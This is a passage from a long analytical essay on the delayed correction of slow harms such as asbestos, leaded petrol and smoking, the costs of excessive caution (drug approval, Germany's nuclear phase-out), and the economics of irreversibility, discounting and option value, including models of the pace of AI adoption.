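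Gee and Greenberg report that asbestos imports into the European Union peaked in the mid-1970s and fell from more than 800,000 tonnes in 1980 to 100,000 in 1993. Germany banned asbestos in 1993, France in 1997 and Britain in 1999. Mesothelioma appears on average about 40 years after first exposure, so most of the people who would die from the asbestos of the 1970s were still alive when the bans came. In 1999 the cancer researcher Julian Peto forecast 250,000 cases of mesothelioma in the European Union over the next 35 years. Gee and Greenberg put the likely total, including lung cancer and asbestosis, at 250,000 to 400,000 deaths.

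The mesothelioma forecast averages about 7,100 cases a year. *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany*, published in 2018, a little over halfway through the forecast period, cites an estimate of 10,000 a year for Europe. The later figure covers more countries, and Peto expected cases to rise before they fell, so the two don't match exactly, but they suggest that the forecast was about the right size.

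The German figures also support the forecast's timing. Germany's use of asbestos levelled off in the 1970s at about 260,000 tonnes a year, and cancers there appeared on average about 38 years after exposure. Recognised cases should therefore have levelled off in the 2010s, and by 2018 they had.

The forecast of total deaths is more doubtful. If 250,000 of the 400,000 deaths are from mesothelioma, only 150,000 remain for lung cancer and asbestosis, or about 4,300 a year. But the 2018 article cites an estimate of 20,000 asbestos-related lung cancers a year in Europe. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, a campaign group, expected that asbestos would have killed 500,000 people in six western European countries alone by 2029.

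Lung cancer probably explains much of this disagreement. Asbestos causes the great majority of mesotheliomas, so researchers can count them fairly directly. Lung cancer caused by asbestos looks like lung cancer caused by smoking, so its cause is often disputed. German authorities accept about 80% of reported mesotheliomas as occupational diseases but only 20% of reported lung cancers. The true toll is therefore probably above 400,000, though nobody knows by how much.

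### The source of the Dutch estimate

The estimate that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims comes from a 1999 study that H. Heerings wrote for the environmental campaign group Greenpeace Netherlands. The Secretariat took the figure from Gee and Greenberg, who took it from that study.

The calculation started from the Dutch Ministry of Health and Social Security's forecast of 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030. If a ban in 1965 would have spared 34,000 of them, or 65%, the other 18,600 were committed harm from earlier exposure. Heerings also estimated that a 1965 ban would have saved 41 billion of the expected 67 billion guilders in building and compensation costs.

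A 65% share is plausible, since European imports peaked about a decade after 1965. But Gee and Greenberg do not explain how Heerings arrived at it, or whether "victims" includes people who fall ill and survive. The count also stops in 2030, although a worker who first breathed asbestos in 1992 would typically develop mesothelioma in about 2032. The estimate suggests that delay caused most of the Dutch toll, but it does not support an exact number.

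### Why new safeguards look successful

Long latency also makes a new safeguard look successful before anyone can judge it. Suppose a factory's dust causes a disease that takes 30 years to appear, and the factory halves the dust and hires 1,000 new workers. None of them will develop the disease for 30 years, whether or not the change was enough to protect them, so the absence of cases in that time is no evidence that the safeguard works.

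Meanwhile, older workers continue to fall ill, and the managers can truthfully say that those workers worked in worse conditions. If the factory reduces its dust again, the managers can later say the same about the new workers.

In the British study of 1930, most of the long-serving workers had asbestosis but none of those with less than four years in the job did, so an inspector who looked only at recent recruits would have found no disease. The London doctor who told a government inquiry about his asbestos patient in 1906 also said that the disease was now less likely to occur because factories were taking considerable trouble over dust. Others repeated versions of that argument for most of the century.

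In 1969 Britain set a limit of 2 million asbestos fibres per cubic metre of air without taking cancer into account. Nine years later, Peto told an inquiry that one in ten workers would develop asbestosis under that limit. Too little time had passed for the health of workers hired since 1969 to show whether he was right.

Healthy survivors added to the false reassurance. When Gee visited British asbestos factories in the 1980s as a trade union adviser, workers pointed to colleagues who had spent decades there and still came to the annual pensioners' party. This evidence left out the colleagues who had died of asbestos disease. Deane had described the same mistake in 1898 and called for comparative death statistics, which she did not have the time or means to collect.

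An effective ban, by contrast, can look like a failure for decades. Twenty-five years after Germany's ban, the number of recognised cases had stopped rising but had not clearly begun to fall.

Measuring asbestos exposure can show an improvement decades before cancer statistics do. In the early 1950s, one in ten measurements in German workplaces exceeded 100 fibres per cubic centimetre. By the early 1980s, one in ten exceeded 3. These measurements could not show that 3 fibres was low enough, because researchers know of no safe level of asbestos.

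Blood tests have a similar use for lead. They showed that children were absorbing less of it while sales of leaded petrol were still falling, so governments did not have to wait for those children to grow up to learn whether the phase-out was working. Such early measurements are most useful when researchers already know how much harm a given exposure does.

### Lead in soil and air

Lead does not break down, so the lead from petrol still exists somewhere. It has cleared fastest from city air. Chen and colleagues report concentrations as low as 10 to 50 nanograms per cubic metre in major cities today, compared with more than 1,000 when cars used leaded petrol. The surface of the North Atlantic recovered over several decades, as dissolved lead fell from a peak of more than 150 picomoles per kilogram of water in the 1970s to between 20 and 40.

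Soil probably keeps lead for centuries. Wind lifts polluted dust back into the air, so people still breathe lead from petrol burned long ago. Researchers can identify this lead because different ores contain lead with different proportions of isotopes, the heavier and lighter forms of an element. Old petrol accounts for an estimated 30–40% of the lead in fine airborne particles in London, 10–40% in Singapore and 4–9% in India.

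Old petrol can account for a high percentage of the lead in air that is not especially dirty. The Indian percentage is low partly because factories, power stations and battery recycling add so much new lead. If London's air contains 10 to 50 nanograms of lead, 3 to 20 of those come from old petrol, which is at most about 2% of the typical level when cars still burned leaded petrol. London's air has therefore recovered most of the way, though city air in general still contains hundreds of times the natural level of lead.

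Old buildings are another lasting source of exposure. Lead paint is still the main source in many older American homes, decades after the United States banned it. Owners can pay to remove paint and asbestos insulation, so this damage is recoverable. Removing asbestos safely from Europe's buildings will cost billions of euros, and the work can expose the people who do it. Cleaning all the soil that petrol has polluted would be a far larger task, and that loss is in practice irreversible for people alive today.

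### What the victims lost and what society kept

Most of the harm was irreversible for the people who suffered it. Later laws could not bring back people who had died of mesothelioma, or restore the IQ points that adults had lost to lead exposure in childhood. Smokers who quit regained some of the life expectancy they had lost, but seldom all of it unless they quit young.

Society, however, could still act. British governments had barely enforced the 1931 asbestos rules by the 1970s, when television programmes drew attention to conditions at a Yorkshire factory. The local member of parliament, Max Madden, made an official complaint about the lack of enforcement. The parliamentary ombudsman criticised the factory inspectors, and in 1976 the government appointed an inquiry.

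The inquiry recommended tighter controls in 1979, but the government acted only after another documentary in 1982. The documentary featured Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old with mesothelioma who had worked at the factory for a few months. Licensing rules and lower dust limits followed in 1984, and a full ban in 1999. Canada challenged France's ban at the World Trade Organization, which upheld it.

Most of the victims could not have done this themselves, because they were dead, dying or unaware that they were ill. Other people could act for them, since asbestos did not take away anyone's right to vote, sue, publish or strike. Nancy Tait, whose husband had died of asbestos disease, helped force one company to pay victims' families more. Lawsuits made company documents public, including evidence that the industry had suppressed early knowledge of the danger.

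The industry did weaken these safeguards. In Germany it gave the Federal Health Agency 2.5 million marks for research that strongly supported the industry's position, and the agency often sided with it. This influence helps explain why correction took so long. But independent scientists, a large trade union and the Federal Environmental Agency could still oppose the industry, and they eventually won.

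Because that ability survived, people could try again after a correction failed. Later British governments could replace both the 1931 rules and the 1969 dust limit. If a harm had also taken away people's power to change the rules, its toll could have kept growing even after everyone knew the cause.

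## The case that the toll was an acceptable price of learning

Britain banned asbestos only after weaker rules had failed. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that societies usually become safer this way, by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. His *Searching for Safety* (1988) argues that taking risks makes life safer and that avoiding change is itself dangerous. If he is right, some of the losses from lead, cigarettes and unsafe cars may have been worth bearing for what people gained and learned in the meantime.

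### Trial and error

Nobody can list all the hazards of a new product in advance, because many appear only after large numbers of people have used it for years. A regulator could demand proof of safety before allowing anything new, a policy Wildavsky called "trial without error". Few new products would pass, so people would keep living with the dangers of the old ones and make fewer of the mistakes they learn from. For example, keeping a new medicine off the market prevents its side effects, but patients continue to die of the disease it treats.

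Caution can also create new dangers. According to the website Contemporary Thinkers, Wildavsky held that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead manufacturers to replace it with one they know much less about. He also objected to rules that prescribe whatever experts currently consider safest, because such rules stop people from finding something safer.

Trial and error also makes societies richer, and wealth reduces risks unrelated to the original product. American road deaths give this claim some support, since deaths per mile would have fallen by more than half even without safer vehicles, partly because of new motorways.

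Wildavsky preferred resilience, the ability to recover from errors and do better afterwards. But *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) made an exception for dangers from which a society could not recover. A few days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Wildavsky defended the thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All" in the letter *Trial Without Error* (1979). The argument still has followers. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2024) drew on the book to criticise SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, and questioned whether a government committee could choose the right safety measures.

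On this view, even a very large toll of delay does not prove that waiting was a mistake. The full comparison is

net loss from waiting = toll of delay − benefits that earlier action would have ended − harm that earlier action would have caused − value of what people learned by waiting

American car standards pass this test easily because their benefits were about 16 times their cost. For other harms, the answer depends on how much damage caution does, which researchers have tried to measure.

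### Deaths from slow drug approval

In 1962 the US Congress required drug companies to prove that a new medicine is effective as well as safe. *New Drug Approval*, a paper in the Cato Journal, reports that by the late 1960s doctors abroad were using new drugs months or years before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them. In a comparison with Britain, American doctors had fewer potentially valuable new drugs to prescribe. The paper treats this lag as better evidence of the law's effect than the fall in the number of new drugs, which had begun before the law took effect and also occurred in other countries.

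*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an essay that argues for reducing or abolishing FDA controls, reports that Gieringer (1985) estimated that delays in drug approval led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. If so, slow drug approval killed far more Americans than late car standards did. But any such estimate depends heavily on which drugs one counts as lifesaving and how many patients would have taken them sooner.

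A change in the speed of approval offers a better test. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help the FDA review applications faster. Philipson's *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimated that the faster reviews brought gains equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. It gave 56,000 years as an extreme upper bound on the life lost to drugs that were submitted under the new system and later withdrawn as unsafe.

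The estimated gain is based on how much earlier access was worth in money to patients and companies, converted into years of life at about $100,000 each, rather than on a count of patients who survived. The estimated loss may be much too low. Reports of side effects implied that the painkiller Vioxx killed 1,349 people before its withdrawal in 2004. But epidemiologists who compared patients of the insurer Kaiser estimated that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks, 44% of them fatal, or about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. If each victim lost five years, Vioxx alone took 190,000 to 310,000 years of life, about as many as the faster reviews gained. But a slower review might also have missed the danger, so only part of that loss can be blamed on speed.

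Other evidence suggests that haste does harm patients. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved just before these informal deadlines are associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially those that regulators rushed most. A drug's dangers have no obvious connection with the calendar, so hurried reviews are a likely explanation.

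The Covid vaccines show how hindsight can make caution look more harmful than it was. Mulligan estimates, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, that a half-year delay in approval cost the United States about a trillion dollars, even though regulators had sped up the process. But the first American authorisation came in December 2020, and half a year earlier the large trials had not yet started. Regulators would have had to approve the vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Lucy Deane's early warning about asbestos raises the same problem of hindsight.

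Some claims about the toll of caution have little support. The risk analyst John Graham blamed government regulation for the "statistical murder" of 60,000 Americans a year. Heinzerling (2002) argued in *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* that nothing in the research Graham had published with Tammy Tengs supported this claim.

### Coal in place of nuclear power

Germany's nuclear phase-out allows a more careful estimate. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the German government decided to close all 17 of the country's reactors by 2022. Because public fear prompted the decision, rather than a change in the plants' economics, comparing electricity production before and after is more likely to isolate the effect of the closures.

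Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data from 2010 to 2017, by which time ten reactors had closed. They trained a machine-learning model to predict how much electricity each power plant would have produced with and without the closures. Nuclear output fell by an average of 53.2 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal generation rose by 28.5 terawatt-hours, gas generation by 8.3, and net imports by 10.2.

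Jarvis and colleagues then estimated the extra pollution from each plant and applied published figures for the harm it does. They found that the closures caused more than 1,100 additional deaths a year. As a check, they used readings from pollution monitors near the plants, counting only people who lived within 20 kilometres. This lowered the estimated mortality cost from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion a year, or about 540 deaths at their value of $7.9 million per death.

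The revised study, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), also lowered its estimate of the total cost to society from about $12 billion a year to between €3 billion and €8 billion, so the estimate of 1,100 deaths a year may be too high. But the effect seems robust. In *Out of phase*, Deschenes (2022) reports that it persisted through 2019, even allowing for the possibility that the closures had encouraged Germany to build wind and solar power faster.

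Other totals vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* puts the avoidable deaths at 5,800, or fewer than 500 a year if the count runs from 2011 to 2023. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet, estimates 24,000, or about 1,600 a year, assuming that fossil fuels replaced almost all of the nuclear power. Several hundred deaths a year is therefore a reasonable estimate, and 1,100 is possible.

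The closures also removed some risk of a nuclear accident. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that Fukushima will cost Japan $330 billion to $750 billion over 40 years. Even if the closures cost Germany only €3 billion a year, they would have to prevent an accident of that size every century or two to break even. For ten reactors, that means one such accident in every 1,000 to 2,000 years of combined operation. Reactors worldwide have run for well over 10,000 years on the same measure, with two accidents on that scale. The closures therefore probably did more harm than good.

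But coal smoke, another slow harm, killed these people. According to Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, new renewable power more than replaced the lost nuclear power. If the reactors had stayed open, the same wind turbines and solar panels could have displaced coal. The deaths resulted from too much caution about nuclear power and too little about coal smoke. Meanwhile, the owners of coal and lignite plants earned about $0.7 billion more a year.

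Caution can also cause deaths without adding pollution. Jarvis and colleagues cite a study of Japan, which found that closing reactors raised electricity prices, so people used less energy and deaths in very cold weather increased substantially.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Drug delays and reactor closures show that caution can do harm, but not how often warnings turn out to be wrong. To find out, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, including some from industry and think tanks, for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume of case studies (2013). They collected 88 cases that someone had described as needless regulation.

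They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not real. For each case they relied on international scientific reviews first, national reviews second, and published studies if there were neither. Their full list divides as follows.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
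|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk created another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were all American. The government required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in humans. It was slow to allow the irradiation of food to kill bacteria, and it encouraged farmers to plant extra maize against a blight that did much less damage than feared. In 1976 it began vaccinating the whole population against a swine flu that never spread.

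Only the flu campaign is known to have killed people. About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when officials suspended the campaign over a rare nerve disease. By mid-December 1976 they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The government recognised its mistake within a year, but took more than a decade to relax its position on food irradiation. Hansen and Tickner argue that false alarms usually do less damage than missed warnings because regulators can correct them quickly.

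Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, responded to an earlier version of the review, by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). He welcomed the attempt but objected that it labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. For example, it treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. By such criteria, even a nonexistent risk could count as real. The list of real risks includes air pollution and damage to the ozone layer, but also benzene in Perrier water and the seasoning monosodium glutamate.

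Hansen and Tickner accept that such judgements are partly subjective. If all 32 uncertain cases had led to regulation and turned out harmless, there would be 36 false alarms instead of 4, even without reclassifying any of the "real" risks. Their figures show that critics of regulation had chosen many poor examples, but not that 4 in 88 precautionary decisions are mistaken, because the 88 cases are a collection of complaints rather than a sample of decisions.

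The review also leaves out the kinds of caution with the largest measured tolls. It counts nuclear power as a case where critics considered only part of the risk, since waste and cost also mattered. It does not examine slow drug approval, because a drug can reach the market late without anyone raising an alarm.

One of the trade-offs shows that regulators can be cautious without banning a substance. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites in cured meat could form substances that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often deadly form of food poisoning. American officials required bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the cancer-causing substances.

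### Ethanol against lead

A past delay was worthwhile only if the benefits people kept depended on the harm. Leaded petrol powered most of the world's cars for decades, but cars did not need lead, since ethanol could also stop engines from knocking. The European Environment Agency reports that the industry rejected much less harmful alternatives because, without patent protection, they would have been far less profitable. Lead therefore benefited society only by what it saved compared with ethanol or another substitute.

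That saving would have had to be large. The agency values the lost IQ at €1.50 per gram of lead emitted in cities, using a discount rate of 1.4%. Petrol contained about a gram of lead per litre until the 1970s, so each litre burned in a city did about €1.50 of damage. At a discount rate of 10%, earnings 30 years away are worth about a twelfth of what they are at 1.4%, and the damage falls to roughly 13 cents a litre. Even then, society would have broken even on fuel that was a tenth ethanol if the ethanol had cost €1.30 a litre more than petrol.

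American farms and distilleries may not have been able to supply a tenth of the country's motor fuel in the 1920s, but even a partial switch would have spared some children. Wildavsky's warning about unfamiliar substitutes also favours ethanol, because people had known the dangers of alcohol for thousands of years, while tetraethyl lead was new and had already killed workers.

Unsafe cars were similar to leaded petrol in this respect, because a collapsible steering column steers as well as a rigid one. Asbestos had thousands of uses and was harder to replace. Smokers would also have lost a pleasure they could not easily have got elsewhere. Wildavsky's defence is therefore stronger for asbestos and cigarettes than for lead, at least until researchers had proved how dangerous those two were.

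### Who bore the losses

Adding up gains and losses across a society can hide that they fall on different people. The makers of leaded petrol earned the profits, and drivers kept whatever they saved on fuel. Children suffered most of the loss of intelligence. They absorb more lead than adults, it does more damage to their developing brains, and none had agreed to the risk. Asbestos companies likewise exposed workers who had little idea of the danger, and many of the people killed by smoking had never chosen to smoke.

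The children would have needed a very large gain in income to compensate them for the lead, so it isn't enough for a defender of trial and error to reply that they also grew up in a richer country. Lead, mostly from petrol, lowered the IQ of Americans born in 1966–1970 by an average of 5.9 points. If each point is worth 2 to 3% of lifetime income, they lost an average of 12 to 18%. Even if the true effect on IQ was half as large, using lead instead of ethanol is very unlikely to have raised their incomes by the 6 to 9% needed to make up for it.

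The same objection applies to excessive caution. Patients who died waiting for a drug did not choose the approval rules, and Germans who breathed coal smoke did not choose which power plants would close first. The victims' lack of consent cannot by itself settle whether a government should have acted. It does mean that a benefit to society as a whole is a weak excuse when nobody compensated the people harmed.

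### Deaths that taught nothing

Trial and error works only if someone checks for errors. For decades hardly anyone checked leaded petrol, and the industry paid for most of the research. Independent researchers could probably have proved the harm before 1979, after far fewer children had been harmed, so much of the damage was probably not needed to learn this.

A long delay between exposure and harm weakens the argument further. If a product causes harm within days, people can try it, notice the mistake and stop. If the harm takes 30 years to appear, millions more people may be exposed before the first cases are seen.

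Much of the toll from smoking came after it was known to cause lung cancer. Ending smoking in 1965 would have prevented 1.7 million lung cancer deaths by 2000. Later research added useful knowledge, such as how much life people regain by quitting at different ages. But researchers learned that from people who quit, and a faster decline in smoking would have given them more quitters to study.

The smoking deaths after 1965 cannot be justified as necessary for discovering that cigarettes kill, since that was already known. They can still be defended as a result of letting adults choose, or on the grounds that faster action would have been too politically damaging.

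### Are corrections coming sooner?

If societies learn from past mistakes, they should get faster at correcting new ones. A few famous cases suggest that they have. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, and Britain took a century to ban it. The agency dates the first clear warning about CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, to 1974, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987, 13 years later. In the United States, the lag was 71 years for leaded petrol and 12 for car safety equipment.

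Such lists are misleading because they include only harms that have already been corrected. A hazard that scientists first warned about in 1990 can appear in a 2026 list only if the correction took 36 years or less. Slower corrections can appear only in later lists. Recent lags would therefore look shorter even if governments had not become faster.

Medicines allow a fairer comparison, because regulators record both deaths and withdrawals. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* examined 95 drugs that regulators withdrew between 1950 and 2013 after deaths. The more recently a drug had gone on sale, the sooner doctors reported the first death. But the time from that report to withdrawal did not get shorter over the 60 years, even though the bias in such lists should have made recent withdrawals look faster.

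## How irreversibility changes the comparison

Societies could still act against every harm described so far, however late they began. Even a very slow correction limits the toll. A loss that nobody can correct has no such limit, so the risk of one may call for more caution than the history of lead, cigarettes and cars suggests. How much more depends on how long the loss would last, how much its later years should count, and whether people can learn about the danger before they take a step they can't undo.

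### Forty years and a thousand years

Suppose a harm causes a society to lose 1 unit of well-being a year. If people correct it after 40 years, the total loss is 40 units. If nobody can correct it and it lasts 1,000 years, the total is 1,000 units, or 25 times as much. The yearly loss is the same in both cases, so comparing yearly figures such as deaths per year would miss the difference.

Discounting future losses shrinks this gap. With a yearly discount rate *r*, a harm of 1 unit a year that lasts *T* years has a present value of

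(1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*

| Discount rate | Harm lasting 40 years | Harm lasting 1,000 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 1,000 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 39.2 | 632 | 16 |
| 1% | 33.0 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 2% | 27.5 | 50 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 17.3 | 20 | 1.2 |

At a 2% discount rate, the last 900 of the 1,000 years add less than 7 units to the total. At that rate, the permanent harm is less than twice as bad as the one people correct after 40 years, compared with 25 times as bad without discounting.

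Economists have argued for a century about whether to discount future losses. Those who favour discounting point out that money invested today grows, so a small sum set aside now could pay for a larger loss later. People in the future will probably also be richer, and extra income matters less to a rich person. But the economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that it was ethically indefensible to give later enjoyments less weight merely because they come later. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government largely followed Ramsey. It discounted by only 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive. Its total rate was about 1.4% a year because it also assumed that incomes would grow.

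The case for discounting is stronger for lost income than for deaths or lost freedom, which matter just as much when the victims are rich. It is also weaker if the harm stops people from getting richer, or if nobody sets money aside to compensate them. But refusing to discount has the awkward consequence that a loss only a twenty-fifth as large each year would do as much damage in 1,000 years as the original harm did in 40. Over an unlimited future, even a tiny permanent loss would outweigh any temporary disaster.

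Whatever the right discount rate, nobody can be sure that a loss will last 1,000 years. If there is a 2% chance each year that something ends the loss, it will last 50 years on average, and the expected total is the same as for a permanent loss discounted at 2% a year. So even a person who gives future generations full weight has to estimate how long the loss would last.

### The value of keeping options open

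Another argument for caution about irreversible choices applies even over a short period. It comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and from Claude Henry, who published a similar result the same year. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, recounts Arrow and Fisher's example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can either preserve or open to loggers. They can preserve it this year and still allow logging next year, but they can't get the old forest back once it has been logged. If they expect to know more next year about what the forest is worth, it makes sense to give up some income to keep the choice open.

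Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses the gain from waiting as the difference between two averages:

option value = E[max(*develop*, *preserve*)] − max(E[*develop*], E[*preserve*])

E is the expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The left-hand term describes a person who learns the truth before picking the better option, and the right-hand term describes one who must pick the option that looks better on average. The difference between the terms doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, and it is never negative, because someone who learns something new can always ignore it. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used only the averages and so left this value out.

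Few researchers have measured how large the option value is in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which the option value justified preserving more forest, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. A survey about improving water quality in an Iowa lake implied a much larger value. The chance to wait and learn was worth more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvements, though the survey covered only 158 people.

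### One technology over two periods

Suppose a new technology has an 80% chance of being safe and people can use it in each of two periods. Each period of use gains 10 units if the technology is safe and loses 30 if it is harmful. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether it is safe, even if no one has used it.

In the first period, adopting the technology brings an average of (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 30), or 2 units. If people can withdraw the technology, they will use it in the second period only if it is safe, which adds an average of 0.8 × 10, or 8 units. Adopting now is therefore worth 10 units. Waiting brings nothing in the first period and 8 units in the second, so it is better to adopt now.

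If people cannot withdraw the technology, a harmful one also loses 30 in the second period. Adopting now is worth 2 + 2, or 4, while waiting is still worth 8, so it is now better to wait, even though the technology and the odds are the same as before. An analyst who used only averages would wrongly choose to adopt now, because they would value waiting at 2, which is what adopting in the second period is worth without learning anything first.

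A slow harm may continue after the product is withdrawn. When the imaginary dust in the earlier example was banned in year 40, 300,000 people who had breathed it were still going to die. If everyone exposed in the first period loses as much in the second, adopting now is again worth only 4, even though the product is gone. Latency can make a technology that is easy to ban as risky as one that nobody can withdraw.

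People must also be willing to use their power to withdraw. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, notes that deciding in stages creates a real option only if there is a credible right to choose later, a limit on the possible loss and a meaningful decision still to make. British governments always had the legal power to ban asbestos, but they took a century to use it. A planner in 1898 who assumed they would act as soon as the harm was clear would have greatly overvalued that option.

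### When only use reveals the harm

The case for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. If people can discover whether the technology is harmful only by using it, waiting leaves them knowing no more in the second period than in the first, so it is worth only 2. Adopting now is then better, even if they can never withdraw the technology.

| Can people withdraw it? | How do they learn the truth? | Adopt now | Wait |
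|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It emerges with time | 10 | 8 |
| No | It emerges with time | 4 | 8 |
| Yes | Only through use | 10 | 2 |
| No | Only through use | 4 | 2 |

Wildavsky's argument for trial and error is most persuasive in this situation. The economist Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes a similar argument about AI. If a regulator can learn about AI's harms only from real use, and can reverse that use, faster adoption is usually better because it reveals problems sooner. If adoption is irreversible, a regulator who expects AI to be beneficial should slow down, while one who expects it to be harmful on balance may still want to allow a little to find out whether it is.

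A society can also adopt a technology partially. In Gans's model, the chance of detecting a harm in the first period equals the share of full adoption. With the numbers above, if adoption can't be reversed, the best choice is to adopt at two-thirds of full scale. That is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for full adoption and 2 for waiting. If a trial at a tenth of full scale were certain to reveal whether the technology is harmful, it would be worth 7.6, nearly as much as finding out without any loss. The most important question is therefore how much exposure it takes to detect the harm.

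A small trial may reveal very little about some harms. Gans notes that laboratory tests can detect a technology's direct effects but not how people and institutions will change once everyone uses it. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change behaviour when it reaches the whole public. With leaded petrol, by contrast, exposure was wide enough to reveal the harm, but hardly anyone tested for it.

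Most of these models favour a gradual start over either a ban or a rush. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that when society learns about risks over time, adoption should start slowly and then speed up. They also find that it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly if it raises productivity faster, provided its potential damage grows in proportion to its benefits.

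Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider a regulator who knows less than the firm developing the technology. The firm is more willing than society to take risks, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. They show that the regulator can do well by capping how far the firm may expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The firm will stay below the cap only when it has seen good reasons for caution, and anything that worries the firm should worry society more. The result doesn't establish where the cap should be or who would enforce it.

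It is also not always best to do all the learning at the start. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses in AI development and accounts for safety research becoming outdated as the systems change. In one version, half of what researchers know stops being useful with each unit of progress in capability. An early pause protects more of the later development, but researchers may learn more useful things from a pause closer to the dangerous systems. Learning first is best if knowledge does not go out of date and research is equally productive throughout.

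### Every death is irreversible

One objection is that "irreversible" applies to almost everything. Sunstein points out that any death is irreversible, and so is the loss of a rock or a refrigerator. An afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working can't be recovered either. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but nobody thinks it calls for special precautions. Many other losses can be reversed at a price, so the practical question is often how much restoration would cost and how long it would take.

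Whether a harm is irreversible depends on whether it is judged for individuals or for society. Deaths from asbestos and cigarettes were irreversible for the victims, but society could still correct the harms. The societal scale is the one that matters when comparing 40 years with 1,000.

Anyone arguing for extra caution has to show that a loss would be large as well as lasting. Sunstein gives the example of a very small forest with no wildlife, whose permanent loss would hardly justify a special principle. A permanent loss of 0.01 units a year comes to 10 units over 1,000 years, a quarter of the total loss from the harm that people corrected after 40 years.

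Sunstein also describes another meaning of irreversibility, which the arithmetic leaves out. When people call the extinction of tigers irreversible, they partly mean that tigers are unique and that money, in any amount, is a different kind of thing. Sunstein thinks this should affect how governments reason about such losses, but is not enough to decide what they should do. People may similarly value a say in how they are governed as something that higher incomes could not replace.

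### Refusing can also be irreversible

Caution can cause permanent losses too, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a slow drug approval. The two-period example includes this kind of loss, since people who wait give up the first period's benefits if the technology turns out to be safe. But it assumes they can still adopt the technology in the second period.

That assumption may be wrong. A temporary ban can become permanent because the experts move to other work or because the industry that replaces the technology lobbies to keep the ban. If people who wait have a 50% chance of never getting another opportunity to adopt, waiting is worth only 4, the same as adopting a technology they can't withdraw. If the chance is higher, adopting now is better.

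Climate policy shows how hard it can be to tell which choice keeps more options open. The American judge Richard Posner argued that cutting emissions early preserves the option to limit warming more cheaply later, since greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for so long. Other analysts have used the same theory to argue for waiting, because a country that builds expensive equipment to cut emissions cannot get its money back if warming turns out to be mild. Sunstein concludes that the right choice depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side, and thinks that for climate change these losses favour early action.

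Option value therefore favours whichever choice is easier to undo, and doesn't give a general reason to refuse new technology. Waiting is often easier to undo, because people can usually adopt a technology later, but this needs evidence in each case.

### How small a chance is worth taking

People take tiny risks of irreversible loss every day, and it would be impossible to live otherwise. The two-period example can be extended to show how small the chance has to be. Suppose that waiting one year would reveal whether the technology is harmful. Adopting it now instead of next year gains 10 if it is safe. If it is harmful, adopting it now costs 30 for each of the *k* years that the harm lasts. With a probability *p* of harm, adopting now is better only if

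10 × (1 − *p*) > 30 × *k* × *p*

| How long the harm would last | Highest acceptable chance of harm, no discounting | Same, discounted at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 25% |
| 40 years | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 years | 0.03% | 0.7% |

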